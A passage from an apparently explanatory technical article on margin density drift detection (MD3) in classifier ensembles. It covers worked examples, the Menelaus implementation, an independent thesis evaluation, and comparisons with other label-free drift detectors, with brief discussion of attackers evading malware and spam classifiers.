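The last column applies the 2/max|wᵢ| formula to the average weights. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* instead ran actual attacks, measuring plain evasion by an attacker who knew the classifier completely. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps, the ordinary machine's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed. The capped machine's rate fell that far only after 15 were changed. Random views spread the weight across features, but capping the weights directly spread it further in this case.

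### A test with 20 features

An experiment in Sethi and Kantardzic's 2017 paper comes close to the idealised model. They generated 1,000 points with 20 features and trained a random subspace ensemble of decision trees on the first 500. Five features had the same distribution in both classes and were useless for telling them apart. In each of the other 15, one class was centred on 0.85 and the other on 0.15, with so little spread that any one of them could separate the classes almost perfectly.

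In the second 500 points, they moved the lower class's mean to 0.75 in a growing number of features, starting with the five useless ones. The table shows how three measures changed from their values on the training data.

| Informative features shifted (of 15) | Rise in error | Rise in margin density | Rise in average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
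| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Margin density and error both jumped to 0.50 because the shifted class made up half the points and they all moved together. Average uncertainty rose when the first informative feature changed, long before the classifier made any extra mistakes. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore regard margin density's later response as an advantage, since it doesn't respond to changes that the ensemble can tolerate. The disadvantage is that margin density rose only one feature before the errors began.

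If each member uses one feature, the idealised model predicts that points enter the region after 4 of the 15 informative features have shifted. If each tree sees half of the 20 features, it has seven or eight informative ones on average. For members that take a majority vote of seven informative features, v is 0.23 after 6 shifts and 0.40 after 7, so points should enter after 7. Points actually entered after 6, which is between the two predictions and closer to the second.

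However, members that take the majority of seven features should also have left the region at 9 shifts, where v reaches 0.77, yet margin density was still high at 9 and 10. One-feature members would not leave until 12. The table stops at 10 without showing an exit, so it can't confirm how many shifts it takes to cross the region completely.

These trees probably behave like one-feature members. A single split on any informative feature nearly always separates the classes, so a tree given ten features may use only one.

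The uncertainty figures support this, assuming they are averages of 1 minus agreement over all the points. Each figure would then equal the share of trees that had switched or, once most had switched, the share that had not. Every figure in the column is a multiple of 0.05, which is one tree in 20.

On this reading, exactly 5 of the 20 trees had switched after both four and five shifts. This 15-to-5 split lies on the edge of the region at θ = 0.5. Sethi and Kantardzic's formula includes the edge, but their description of the experimental settings counts only points with a confidence below 0.5. If the program followed the description, the points would enter the region at six shifts, as they did. If it had included the edge, they would have entered at four, as the one-feature model predicts.

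The remaining difference is that errors began when 7 features had shifted, not 8, the smallest majority of 15. Twenty trees can't be divided evenly among 15 features, and by the same interpretation, 11 of the trees relied on the 7 shifted features. The last two rows imply that 13 trees had switched and then only 12, so the ensemble probably varied from row to row. The result comes from one small artificial dataset, but it suggests that the number of features a member uses matters more than the number it is given.

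### Real features and real attackers

Some real features are more informative than others, so an attacker starts with the ones that most members rely on. Real features also depend on one another. If ten features come in pairs that always change together, an attacker can make the eight changes needed for a clean crossing with one-feature members in only four actions.

The number of features changed can be almost meaningless when features are continuous. Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker can get past a linear classifier by changing just one continuous feature. The best choice is the feature with the most weight relative to the penalty for changing it, and the attacker moves it as far as necessary. A voting ensemble of linear members is only slightly better protected, because a large enough change to one feature flips every member in which it has nonzero weight. With half the features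 in each view, changing one feature this way flips up to half the votes, and changing two flips just over three quarters. Two changes are therefore enough to cross the region cleanly at θ = 0.5, however many features there are.

Extreme values affect trees less than linear members, because once a feature has passed all of a tree's thresholds for it, moving it further doesn't change the tree's output. Restricting each feature to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, also limits how much changing one feature can affect a linear member.

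Some changes are much harder to make than others. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* notes that an attacker can safely add permissions to an Android app, or add code that never runs, but that removing a permission would damage the app's functions. Lowd and Meek allow for such differences by weighting changes to each feature separately, so removing the product's name from a spam email can count as a larger change than removing most other words.

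In the idealised model with one-feature members, the attacker can't make a clean crossing if at least D(1 − θ)/2 of the features are unchangeable. With ten features and θ = 0.5, three unchangeable features are enough to prevent this. The attacker can still win the majority vote by changing the other seven, but the input will remain in the disagreement region. With five unchangeable features, the attacker can't win the vote.

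## How does the region reveal drift without labels?

An operator can count the inputs that fall in the disagreement region without knowing their correct labels. If their share of all inputs moves away from its usual value, the incoming data has probably changed in a way that affects the classifiers' votes. Sethi and Kantardzic's *Don't Pay for Validation* (2015) turned this idea into an algorithm called Margin Density Drift Detection, or MD3. By 2017 they had revised its alarm rule and extended it from support vector machines to random subspace ensembles.

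The revised algorithm first tracks margin density, which needs no labels. If the density looks abnormal, the algorithm obtains labels for a batch of new inputs and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. The operator retrains the classifier only if accuracy has fallen.

### Establishing the normal density

Some inputs normally fall in the region even when the data is stable, so MD3 first uses cross-validation to estimate how many to expect. It splits the labelled training data into, say, ten folds, trains on nine of them and measures the density of uncertain inputs in the tenth, then repeats this until each fold has been held out once. The mean of the ten densities is the reference density, MD_ref, and their standard deviation is σ_ref. The same ten runs also give a reference accuracy and its standard deviation.

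Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, so each of the ten bands holds 100, and the bands contain 5, 6, 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 12, 14 and 15 uncertain inputs. Then MD_ref is 0.10 and σ_ref is 0.03.

Counting on held-out bands matters most for fully grown trees. They almost always agree on their own training data, so a reference measured there would be close to zero and ordinary new inputs would look like drift. *Detecting Concept Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Andre, 2023), a Delft bachelor's thesis that reimplemented several versions of MD3, reports that the 2015 version took its first density from the training data. But that version used a support vector machine, which normally leaves some of its training examples inside the margin.

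The 2015 version also had a cruder alarm. It recorded the highest and lowest densities so far and signalled drift when the difference between them exceeded a fixed threshold, which Andre set at 0.075. A fixed threshold does not account for density varying more on some data than on others. Two stable batches of 100 inputs differ in density by more than 0.075 about 28% of the time if the normal density is 0.4, but less than 0.1% of the time if it is 0.02. The 2017 version largely removes this problem by measuring the threshold in standard deviations.

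### The moving average

After training, MD3 updates its density estimate with every new input:

MD_t = λ MD_(t−1) + (1 − λ) S(x)

S(x) is 1 if the input x falls in the region and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the estimate forgets old inputs. MD3 raises a warning when

|MD_t − MD_ref| > s σ_ref

where s is a sensitivity that the operator chooses. Menelaus, an open-source library that includes MD3, uses s = 2 and ten bands unless told otherwise. With the numbers above, a warning then requires the density to fall below 0.04 or rise above 0.16.

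Here are five updates with λ = 0.99, starting from the reference density:

| Input | In the region? | Calculation | New density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.99 × 0.1000 + 0.01 | 0.1090 |
| 2 | No | 0.99 × 0.1090 | 0.1079 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.99 × 0.1079 + 0.01 | 0.1168 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.99 × 0.1168 + 0.01 | 0.1257 |
| 5 | No | 0.99 × 0.1257 | 0.1244 |

Three uncertain inputs out of five is far above the normal rate, but the estimate is still well short of 0.16. If the true density jumps from 0.10 to some new value q and stays there, the estimate after t inputs is on average

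q − (q − 0.10)λᵗ

The next table shows when this average passes 0.16, for two values of λ.

| Density after the drift (q) | Inputs until a warning, λ = 0.99 | Inputs until a warning, λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Average never reaches 0.16 | Average never reaches 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 92 | 916 |
| 0.50 | 17 | 163 |
| 1.00 | 7 | 69 |

The slower setting, λ = 0.999, takes about ten times as long to respond but gives fewer false warnings. If inputs are independent and the true density stays at 0.10, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.021 at λ = 0.99 and 0.007 at λ = 0.999. The warning limits are 0.06 from the reference, or 2.8 standard deviations at λ = 0.99 and 8.9 at λ = 0.999. A long stable stream would therefore trigger an occasional false warning at λ = 0.99 and almost none at λ = 0.999.

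By default, Menelaus sets λ to (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of reference examples, so 1,000 examples give λ = 0.999. A large training set therefore makes the detector slow, which the operator may not realise.

The number of bands also matters because smaller bands have noisier densities, which raises σ_ref and widens the limits. With five bands of 200, as in Andre's tests, σ_ref in the example would be about 0.021 instead of 0.03, so the alarm would be more sensitive at the same s = 2.

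Real inputs are often not independent. For example, spam on a Monday morning may differ from spam on a Sunday. Menelaus shuffles the training data before dividing it, so each band contains a mixture of times. As a result, σ_ref leaves out most of this regular variation, and a harmless weekly cycle could look like drift.

### Why the alarm works in both directions

A rise in density is the obvious warning sign of drift, but a fall can also indicate it. Inputs that the members used to disagree on may have moved to where the members agree, possibly on the wrong class.

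In practice, the lower limit often has no effect. With bands of 100 and s = 2, it is below zero whenever the normal density is under about 3.8%, so even a density of zero would not trigger a warning. Accurate ensembles on easy data are the most likely to have such low densities, and for them MD3 effectively detects only increases in density.

### From a warning to retraining

A high margin density implies a minimum average error rate for the members. On every input in the region, at least (1 − θ)/2 of the members vote with the minority. With two classes, either the minority or the majority is wrong, so at least that fraction of the members misclassifies the input. The members' average error rate is therefore at least (1 − θ)/2 times the margin density, or 12.5% when θ and the density are both 0.5.

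However, this only describes how the members vote, and their majority could still be right about every input. A 15-to-5 split counts as uncertain, but if the 15 are always right, the operator loses nothing by keeping the old ensemble. MD3 therefore obtains labels before anyone retrains.

The second stage compares accuracy on the newly labelled batch with the reference accuracy. Menelaus confirms drift if accuracy has fallen by more than s standard deviations. Suppose the reference accuracy is 95% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. At s = 2, Menelaus confirms drift if accuracy on the new batch is below 91%, and otherwise dismisses the warning. A rise in accuracy doesn't count as drift because it leaves nothing to repair.

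The check prevents unnecessary retraining, but it can't catch drift that leaves the density within its limits, because MD3 then never requests the labels that would show the drop in accuracy.

Menelaus needs new labels even when the warning is then dismissed. By default it requires as many as there were reference examples, which is 1,000 in the example. It also accepts no new inputs until all the labels have arrived, so if labelling takes a week, monitoring stops for a week. If the density has settled at a new, harmless level, the operator has to update the reference, or the next input will set off the same warning.

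Software that implements the method can also depart from it, as the default margin test in Menelaus does. For a linear support vector machine, an input lies in the margin when |w·x + b| ≤ 1, but Menelaus first divides b by the weight of the second feature. If the weights are 1 and 0.5 and b is 2, the code checks whether |w·x + 4| ≤ 1, which selects inputs with true scores between −3 and −1. These inputs are all on one side of the boundary, and only those scoring exactly −1 are in the real margin. An operator can avoid this by supplying a different test, which is necessary anyway for an ensemble.

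Lu, Lu and colleagues argue in a later paper, *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, that detectors based on error rates often miss the early stage of drift, when the data has changed but the error rate has not. They track the classifier's uncertainty to catch that stage. MD3 might detect the same change in its first stage, then dismiss it in the second because accuracy was still normal. Dismissing it loses the operator time if the drift continues, but avoids a pointless retraining if the drift stops. In the experiment with 20 features, average uncertainty likewise rose well before margin density did.

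### Three shifts in two dimensions

In Sethi and Kantardzic's 2017 tests on artificial data with two features, the classifier remained correct when points moved away from the boundary. Margin density did not rise, and MD3 correctly did not signal drift. Density did rise when points moved towards the boundary, and MD3 detected the drift. However, shifting all the features at once raised error by 0.5 but left density almost unchanged.

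A simple example shows why. Take two decision trees that each see one feature and vote "malicious" above 0.5. Half the inputs are legitimate and lie near the point (0.25, 0.25), and the other half are malicious and lie near (0.75, 0.75). Now move the malicious inputs and leave the trees as they are:

| New position of the malicious inputs | Votes on them | Margin density | Share of all inputs that both trees get wrong |
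|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.95) | Both "malicious" | 0 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | One each | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | Both "legitimate" | 0 | 0.5 |

The first and third rows have the same margin density, although the first change is harmless and the third makes the classifier useless. No setting of θ, λ or s can distinguish them, because the votes do not reflect the difference.

The blind spot is worst for sudden changes. If the inputs drift gradually from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.25, 0.25), some will probably pass one threshold before the other, and the trees will disagree about those inputs. MD3 can detect the drift if the crossing lasts long enough. At λ = 0.999, a crossing that raises the density from 0.10 to 0.50 for 100 inputs would usually end before the estimate reached 0.16.

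Sethi and Kantardzic reply that such complete shifts are rare and that novelty detectors are better suited to them. A novelty detector looks for inputs unlike anything in the training data, regardless of the classifier's output. This is a fair answer for many accidental shifts. If an update to the feature-extraction program doubles every value, the new inputs will probably land where there were no training examples, and a novelty detector should flag them. But complete shifts may be less rare than Sethi and Kantardzic suggest, since one faulty update like this can change every feature at once.

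The reply is much weaker when the drift is deliberate. In the third row of the table, the malicious inputs overlap the legitimate ones, so nothing about them is novel. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, conceded that an attacker who avoids the uncertain region could fool MD3. They describe attackers who send test inputs to learn how the classifier behaves, then build attacks that it accepts with high confidence. Such attacks overlap with legitimate training data, which also makes it hard to retrain the classifier afterwards. MD3 assumes nothing about the cause of drift, which they had counted as a strength in 2017 but by 2018 considered a weakness in security applications.

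### Drift added to six datasets

Real data seldom comes with a record of when it drifted, so Sethi and Kantardzic also added drift to six existing datasets. They ranked the features by how much each contributes to the classification, then altered either the top 25% or the bottom 25%. A good detector should signal drift when the top features are altered, which should damage the classifier, but not when the bottom features are altered, which should do little harm.

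The two tests are well chosen because together they rule out a detector that responds to every change, which would fail the second, and one that never responds, which would fail the first. For comparison, Sethi and Kantardzic used two other detectors. One has every label and tracks a moving average of the classifier's errors. The other, proposed by Ditzler and Polikar in 2011, uses no labels and measures the difference between the distributions of the features in old and new data, using the Hellinger distance.

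Sethi and Kantardzic sum up the 2017 results, from these datasets and the real streams together, as performance similar to the labelled detector with fewer false alarms than the Hellinger detector. The second finding follows from how the two methods work. Suppose a feature with two values, 0 and 1, goes from being 1 in 10% of inputs to being 1 in 50% of them. Its Hellinger distance is then

√[(√0.5 − √0.1)² + (√0.5 − √0.9)²] ≈ 0.46

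on a scale from 0 to √2. The result is the same whether the classifier relies on the feature or ignores it. Margin density changes only if the feature affects some of the votes.

The test changes only a quarter of the features, so many ensemble members still have unaffected features to rely on. A random subspace ensemble is best equipped to detect this kind of drift. The results on the six datasets therefore support the claim that MD3 can tell relevant changes from irrelevant ones when the change is partial, but they don't show how often it would miss a change that affects most of the informative features at once.

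### Real streams

The more demanding tests used four security datasets: two collections of emails, the phishing web pages and the network traffic. Here the changes were already in the data, and Sethi and Kantardzic treated each dataset as a stream of inputs. MD3 used between 5.3% and 18.9% of the labels, and its accuracy was on average within about 1% of the fully labelled detector's.

On a stream of 10,000 inputs, an operator would have to pay people to label only between 530 and 1,890 of them for nearly the same accuracy as labelling them all. In the phishing data, the tree ensemble detected only one drift, but retraining after it prevented about four errors per 100 pages.

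How many labels MD3 saves depends heavily on how often the data drifts. It requests one batch of labels per warning, so a stable stream needs almost none, while a stream that changes constantly could need labels most of the time. The four streams each contained few real drifts, which favours MD3.

Having so few drifts also makes it hard to say how reliable the detector is. A detector with a true success rate of only 48% would still catch four drifts out of four about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score is compatible with a wide range of true success rates. Accuracy figures look much more precise because they come from thousands of inputs, but most of the difference between two detectors can depend on whether each one noticed a single drift.

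Sethi and Kantardzic also tested MD3 beyond spam and network attacks, on one stream of electricity prices and one of forest cover. Nobody knows exactly when either stream drifts, so Andre had to define drift for the electricity data, where the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. The thesis compared seven types of classifier and chose the one with the highest average accuracy, about 85.6%. It then counted a batch as drifted if that classifier's accuracy on it was more than one standard deviation, or 5.4 points, below that average.

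By this rule, about 16% of batches would count as drifted even if accuracy varied only at random, and a detector would score worse for correctly ignoring them. Final accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't require a list of true drifts, but it depends on both the quality of the warnings and the benefit of retraining. Extra retraining on recent data can raise accuracy even after a false warning.

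### How much does θ matter?

Sethi and Kantardzic recommend a θ between 0.25 and 0.75, based on their tests of the tree ensembles. Every value they tried in that range worked, and only a very low value, 0.05, caused problems.

This range is plausible given how the votes split. In the earlier example of 20 members that each draw half the features, a change to one dominant feature flips every member that holds it. The table gives the chance that the resulting split falls in the region at different values of θ.

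| θ | Most lopsided split in the region | Chance that the change lands in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 to 10 | 17.6% |
| 0.25 | 12 to 8 | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 15 to 5 | 98.8% |
| 0.75 | 17 to 3 | 99.96% |

At 0.05 the region is so narrow that most changes skip over it. Widening it from 0.5 to 0.75 gains almost nothing. Real drift is messier, because members react to different degrees and inputs change in different ways, but it is still very unlikely that most drifted inputs would split the trees exactly ten to ten.

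Raising θ puts more ordinary inputs in the region, a drawback the table doesn't show. If the normal density is already 0.4, it can rise by at most 0.6, and with bands of 100 the standard deviation is about 0.05 instead of 0.03, so a warning needs a larger change. The tests give no reason to prefer a value near 1. Starting at 0.5 is unlikely to be a serious mistake, and an operator has more to gain from choosing λ and s carefully.

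### Whose accuracy does the density predict?

In the experiments with tree ensembles, the ensemble was used only to detect drift. A separate support vector machine made the predictions, and the accuracy figures are for that machine. Every detector used the same predictor, so a difference in accuracy reflects when each detector triggered retraining. This is also why the L1 model that missed the phishing drift had exactly the same accuracy as using no drift detection.

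The drawback is that the trees' disagreement is then only indirect evidence about the support vector machine, because the two could rely on different features. Drift in a feature that matters to the machine but to few of the trees would reduce accuracy without raising density, and drift in a feature that matters to many trees but not to the machine would cause a false warning. Andre notes that the original idea assumes the detector and the predictor are the same model, but found that detectors built on different classifiers tended to react to drift in the same places. This is reassuring for data where any good classifier has to use roughly the same evidence, but less so for data with many interchangeable features, which random subspaces need.

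The Hellinger detector tests all the features without using any information about the classifier, so almost any method that took the classifier into account would probably raise fewer false alarms. For instance, an operator could apply the same Hellinger test only to the features that the classifier weights heavily, or to the classifier's output scores, without needing an ensemble. Beating the ordinary Hellinger detector therefore shows that ignoring irrelevant changes helps, but not that counting split votes is the best way to do so.

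## How does it compare with other ways of detecting drift without labels?

The Delft bachelor's thesis is the most direct independent test of margin density, and the method performed much worse there than in its inventors' tests. Andre compared six detectors. Two were the 2015 and 2017 versions of MD3, each with a support vector machine. The other four were random subspace ensembles of either 20 decision trees or 20 nearest-neighbour classifiers, each in an ordinary version and a "fuzzy" version that gives more weight to evenly split votes.

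Each detector trained on the first third of a dataset and then checked the rest in batches, with no new labels and no retraining. The tasks were to predict rain in Nebraska, flight delays and changes in electricity prices. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of drifted batches that the detector flagged, and the second is the share of other batches that it flagged by mistake.

| Detector | Weather, monthly batches | Electricity | Flights |
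|---|---|---|---|
| MD3, 2015 version | 100% / 99.6% | 100% / 96% | 0% / 0% |
| MD3, 2017 version | 100% / 100% | 89% / 96% | 0% / 0% |
| Trees | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84% / 86% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Fuzzy trees | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Fuzzy nearest neighbours | 83% / 78% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

If a detector flagged batches at random, the two figures in each cell would be equal. None of these does more than about 5 points better. Andre concluded that margin density is unreliable without labels when the data drifts more than once, though with tuning it can find the first drift in artificial data.

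### Why were there so many false alarms?

The percentages for the electricity data imply 83 batches, of which 56 had drifted. The 2015 version flagged 82 of the 83, and the 2017 version flagged 76. In Sethi and Kantardzic's own test on the same data, MD3 signalled only two drifts.

Much of this gap probably comes from leaving out the retraining. In the full algorithm, the first confirmed warning leads to retraining and a new reference density. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) describes a lasting change in the electricity data on 2 May 1997, when a wider market opened and three features that had been constant began to vary. Andre's training data ends before that date, so nearly all the test batches come from the new market. If a detector still compares them with the old market, its repeated warnings are justified.

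The 2015 version also keeps raising alarms after the first one, because it responds to the gap between its highest and lowest densities, and that gap can't shrink until someone resets it. This fits the results, in which 26 of the 27 undrifted electricity batches set off an alarm.

The 2017 version has a different problem. It measures the normal variation in density on five large folds of the training data, but Andre applied it to much smaller batches, whose densities vary more by chance. The weather folds held about 1,210 days and the monthly batches held 30. If the days were independent and nothing had changed, a limit of two standard deviations would still flag roughly three quarters of the batches. For electricity, with folds of about 3,020 and batches of 365, it would flag about half. Andre reports similar electricity results with other numbers of folds, so batch size can't be the only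 cause.

In the artificial data, the batches of 10,000 were larger than the folds of 6,000, and the same calculation gives about 1%. On this data, the 2017 version caught abrupt drift immediately with no false alarms in two of the three datasets, but it raised false alarms in the third. Changing the settings could fix the results on individual datasets, but no single setting worked on all of them. Andre objects that finding the right setting requires an example of the drift, which defeats the purpose of the detector.

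The tree ensembles had a reference density of exactly zero, with a standard deviation of zero, so a single uncertain input was enough to raise an alarm. Andre (2023), in *Margin Density Based Drift Detection*, a poster on the same study, suggests that the data had too few features. It seems more likely that the program measured the reference incorrectly. The ensembles raised alarms on artificial batches from before the drift, so their trees disagreed about some ordinary new inputs. A reference taken from held-out data should have included some of that disagreement. Fully grown trees usually have a density of zero on their own training data, so the program may have measured the reference on that data instead.

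The thesis is therefore good evidence against running MD3's warning stage alone for long periods. It provides little evidence about the full algorithm, and almost none about tree ensembles with a correctly measured reference.

### Other detectors on the same data

These datasets are also hard for other methods. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared detectors that track a classifier's errors, and so need every label, with detectors that track only the feature distribution. They did not test margin density.

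On the electricity data, ADWIN, which looks for a change in the average of recent errors, found the right week with no false alarms. So did one of the feature-based detectors. Most of the others also flagged the earlier weeks. On the flight data, every detector that found the drift also raised a false alarm. However, each test had only two clean batches before the drift, so the false-alarm rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

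Two benchmarks from 2026 improve on this kind of test. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffle real data to remove any existing drift, then add a change at a known point. They choose each detector's settings on six datasets and test it on a seventh. Settings chosen this way worked significantly better than the defaults. This procedure would partly answer Andre's objection about tuning, because an operator could tune MD3 on artificial changes to other data. Its success would still depend on the real drift resembling the artificial kind.

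The other benchmark, *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), covers ten detectors that all track errors, so it provides no new evidence on margin density. But it does show how much a detector's ranking can depend on the classifier it monitors. On one artificial stream, the detector DDM came first of three when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier and last when it monitored a decision tree. The score combined speed, missed drifts and the time between false alarms.

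### The Prediction Uncertainty Index

To catch drift before errors rise, Lu and colleagues track the Prediction Uncertainty Index. For an input xᵢ whose true class is yᵢ, they define it as

uᵢ = 1 − f(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where f(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Suppose it gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on last month's inputs and 0.6 on this month's. With two classes, every prediction is still right and the error rate is still zero, but the index has risen from 0.1 to 0.4.

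The index needs the true class of every input, so it is an alternative to error rates but not to MD3. Without labels, an operator could use 1 minus the highest probability. That equals the index when the prediction is right, but a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence would score 0.1 instead of 0.9. Like margin density, the unlabelled version therefore misses confident mistakes.

Lu and colleagues sort the index values into a histogram, with all the misclassified inputs in one bin, and use a chi-square test to compare older data with newer data. They prove that identical histograms imply equal error rates, which follows almost directly from giving the errors their own bin. They also prove that the histograms can differ even when the error rates are equal.

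The histogram test can also be slower than a simpler test to find a rise in errors. At the 5% level, a test of the error rate alone needs a chi-square value above 3.84. A histogram with one bin for errors and ten for correct predictions has 10 degrees of freedom, so it needs a value above 18.3. If the error rate changes but the correct predictions keep the same spread across their bins, a value of 10 would trigger the error-rate test but not the histogram test. The detector also tries every dividing point between old and new data and keeps the strongest result without correcting for the number of attempts, which makes false alarms more likely.

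Lu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the classifier after it adapted, not how many drifts the detector found. Against seven error-based detectors, theirs ranked first in 17 of 24 comparisons when the classifier learned continuously, and in 15 of 24 when it retrained only after an alarm. They entered their detector at three thresholds and counted a win by any of them. The electricity results are less favourable:

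| Classifier | Learning continuously: best new / best older detector | Retraining only after an alarm: best new / best older detector |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 74.9% / 72.3% | 69.4% / 69.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 70.9% / 70.1% | 62.8% / 70.0% |
| Incremental decision tree | 73.9% / 74.8% | 71.8% / 74.8% |

The timing of alarms should matter most in the right-hand column, and the new detector lost there with all three classifiers. It may have raised alarms at the wrong times, or retraining on recent data alone may have left too few examples. Lu and colleagues give the second explanation for their method's weaker results on flight data. Accuracy after retraining can't distinguish between these explanations, and Cerqueira and colleagues raise this as a general objection to testing detectors this way.

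### Training classifiers to disagree

The members of a random subspace ensemble disagree only where their feature views lead them to different answers. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents a method called the Detectron, which deliberately looks for disagreement. It trains new classifiers to perform as well as the deployed one on the old data but to disagree with it on a sample of incoming inputs.

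Contradicting the deployed classifier on new inputs is difficult if they resemble the old ones, because it would also mean misclassifying similar training examples. If the training data doesn't cover the new inputs, many different answers for them fit that data equally well. The deployed classifier's answer is then partly arbitrary, even if every member of an ordinary ensemble would give the same one.

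With N new inputs, each disagreement is worth 1/(N + 1) as much as one correct training example. For 50 inputs, disagreeing on all of them earns 50/51, so it is never worth getting an extra training example wrong. The first classifier tries to contradict the deployed one on the whole sample. The next tries only on the inputs where the first failed, and so on for up to five classifiers. The test statistic is

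φ = (inputs on which at least one new classifier disagrees) / N

To find out how high φ gets without drift, the operator repeats the procedure 100 times on fresh samples of old data. The operator raises an alarm if φ for the new inputs is above the 95th percentile of those runs, which sets the false-alarm rate at about 5%. A second version compares the uncertainty of the classifiers' averaged predictions, measured by entropy, instead of counting disagreements.

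The table shows how often three methods detected a harmful change when given 10 inputs and when given 50. The photographs came from a newer collection built to match an older one, the tissue slides from a different hospital, and the heart-disease records from different countries' health systems.

| Method | Photographs | Tissue slides | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23% / 74% | 10% / 13% | 2% / 32% |
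| Detectron, disagreement | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% | 24% / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |

The method in the first row is the most relevant to margin density because it uses disagreement between classifiers that weren't trained to disagree. On the tissue slides, it barely responded to a change that the Detectron almost always detected. But its ensemble consisted of neural networks that all saw the same features, so the comparison doesn't show how a random subspace ensemble would have done.

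The Detectron's 5% false-alarm rate applies to unchanged data, and the main experiments don't measure how often it reacts to harmless changes. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives an example of a harmless change, which is blacking out the corners of images of handwritten digits. A small neural network remains almost 100% accurate on these images because the digits are in the middle.

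Whether the Detectron ignores such a change depends on how flexible its classifiers are. In another of Ginsberg's examples, the true boundary is a quadratic curve. Straight-line classifiers can't disagree even on inputs far from the training data, so they miss the change. Quadratic classifiers disagree on the distant inputs but not on nearby ones. More flexible curves disagree on both, which could cause false alarms. Training for too long has a similar effect, because large networks eventually learn to disagree on everything, including unchanged data.

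### Monitoring without the training data

Every time it checks a sample, the Detectron has to train new classifiers and needs the original training data, which can be a problem with medical records. D3M, a method from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), avoids both requirements.

D3M uses a neural network that learns a probability distribution over its final outputs instead of one fixed set. For each batch, D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from this distribution and compares each with the network's average prediction. It takes the highest disagreement rate among them and raises an alarm if that rate exceeds a limit set earlier on held-out data. Monitoring requires only running the network and drawing samples.

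Nguyen and colleagues also gave D3M a better test of harmless change. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then monitored it in half-year periods. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the change. This is the most realistic evidence that a disagreement monitor can distinguish harmful from harmless change, though it comes from one dataset.

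On the three tasks in the previous table, D3M's detection rates with 50 inputs were 74%, 99% and 69%. The rates varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart disease. Nguyen and colleagues describe D3M as competitive with the Detectron, but their comparison is too generous to D3M. They allow a 10% false-alarm rate, while their Detectron figures are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% rate. They also leave out the Detectron's stronger entropy version. With 20 heart-disease records, that version detected the change 88% of the time, compared with 25% for D3M.

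### Trees that learn one example at a time

Ginsberg and colleagues used boosted decision trees for the heart-disease records, where the entropy version reached 100%. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar idea worked poorly with trees.

One method splits each batch in half, makes two copies of an ensemble of 100 classifiers, and trains each copy on one half with the predicted labels reversed. It then uses a statistical test to compare the disagreement within the two copies. On one artificial stream with abrupt drifts, the method with neural networks as the classifiers took 490 inputs on average to detect a drift and raised no false alarms. With trees, it took 2,000 inputs and raised 18 false alarms. A detector with access to the labels took 61 inputs and raised two false alarms.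 Trees also did worse than neural networks on most of the other streams.

The results probably conflict because the trees learn differently. Ginsberg and colleagues trained new trees from scratch, so every split could be chosen to suit the new goal. Sá Neves and colleagues used incremental trees, which grow as data arrives and rarely revise earlier splits, so a small batch of reversed labels has little effect on them. Sá Neves and colleagues also blame this rigidity, though they tested only artificial data streams and did not try retraining the trees from scratch.

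This result shouldn't count against MD3, because its trees are not trained to disagree. The same study includes a detector called D3, which raised up to 56 false alarms on a stream, and cites the 2015 MD3 paper as its source. D3 is also the name of an unrelated detector, so it is unclear which one the study tested, and those figures are not reliable evidence about margin density either.

### Which changes does each method miss?

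| Method | Labels for new inputs | Cost of monitoring | Harmless change | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin density (MD3) | None for a warning, one batch to confirm it | Low | Ignores features that don't affect the votes | Members that are confidently wrong together |
| Tests on each feature | None | Low | Reacts to any change in a feature | Changes only in how features combine |
| Prediction Uncertainty Index | All | Low per input, but many repeated tests | Reacts to a change in confidence even if errors stay level | All drift until labels arrive |
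| Detectron | None | High: up to five new classifiers per sample | Depends on how flexible the classifiers are | New inputs that resemble training data of another class |
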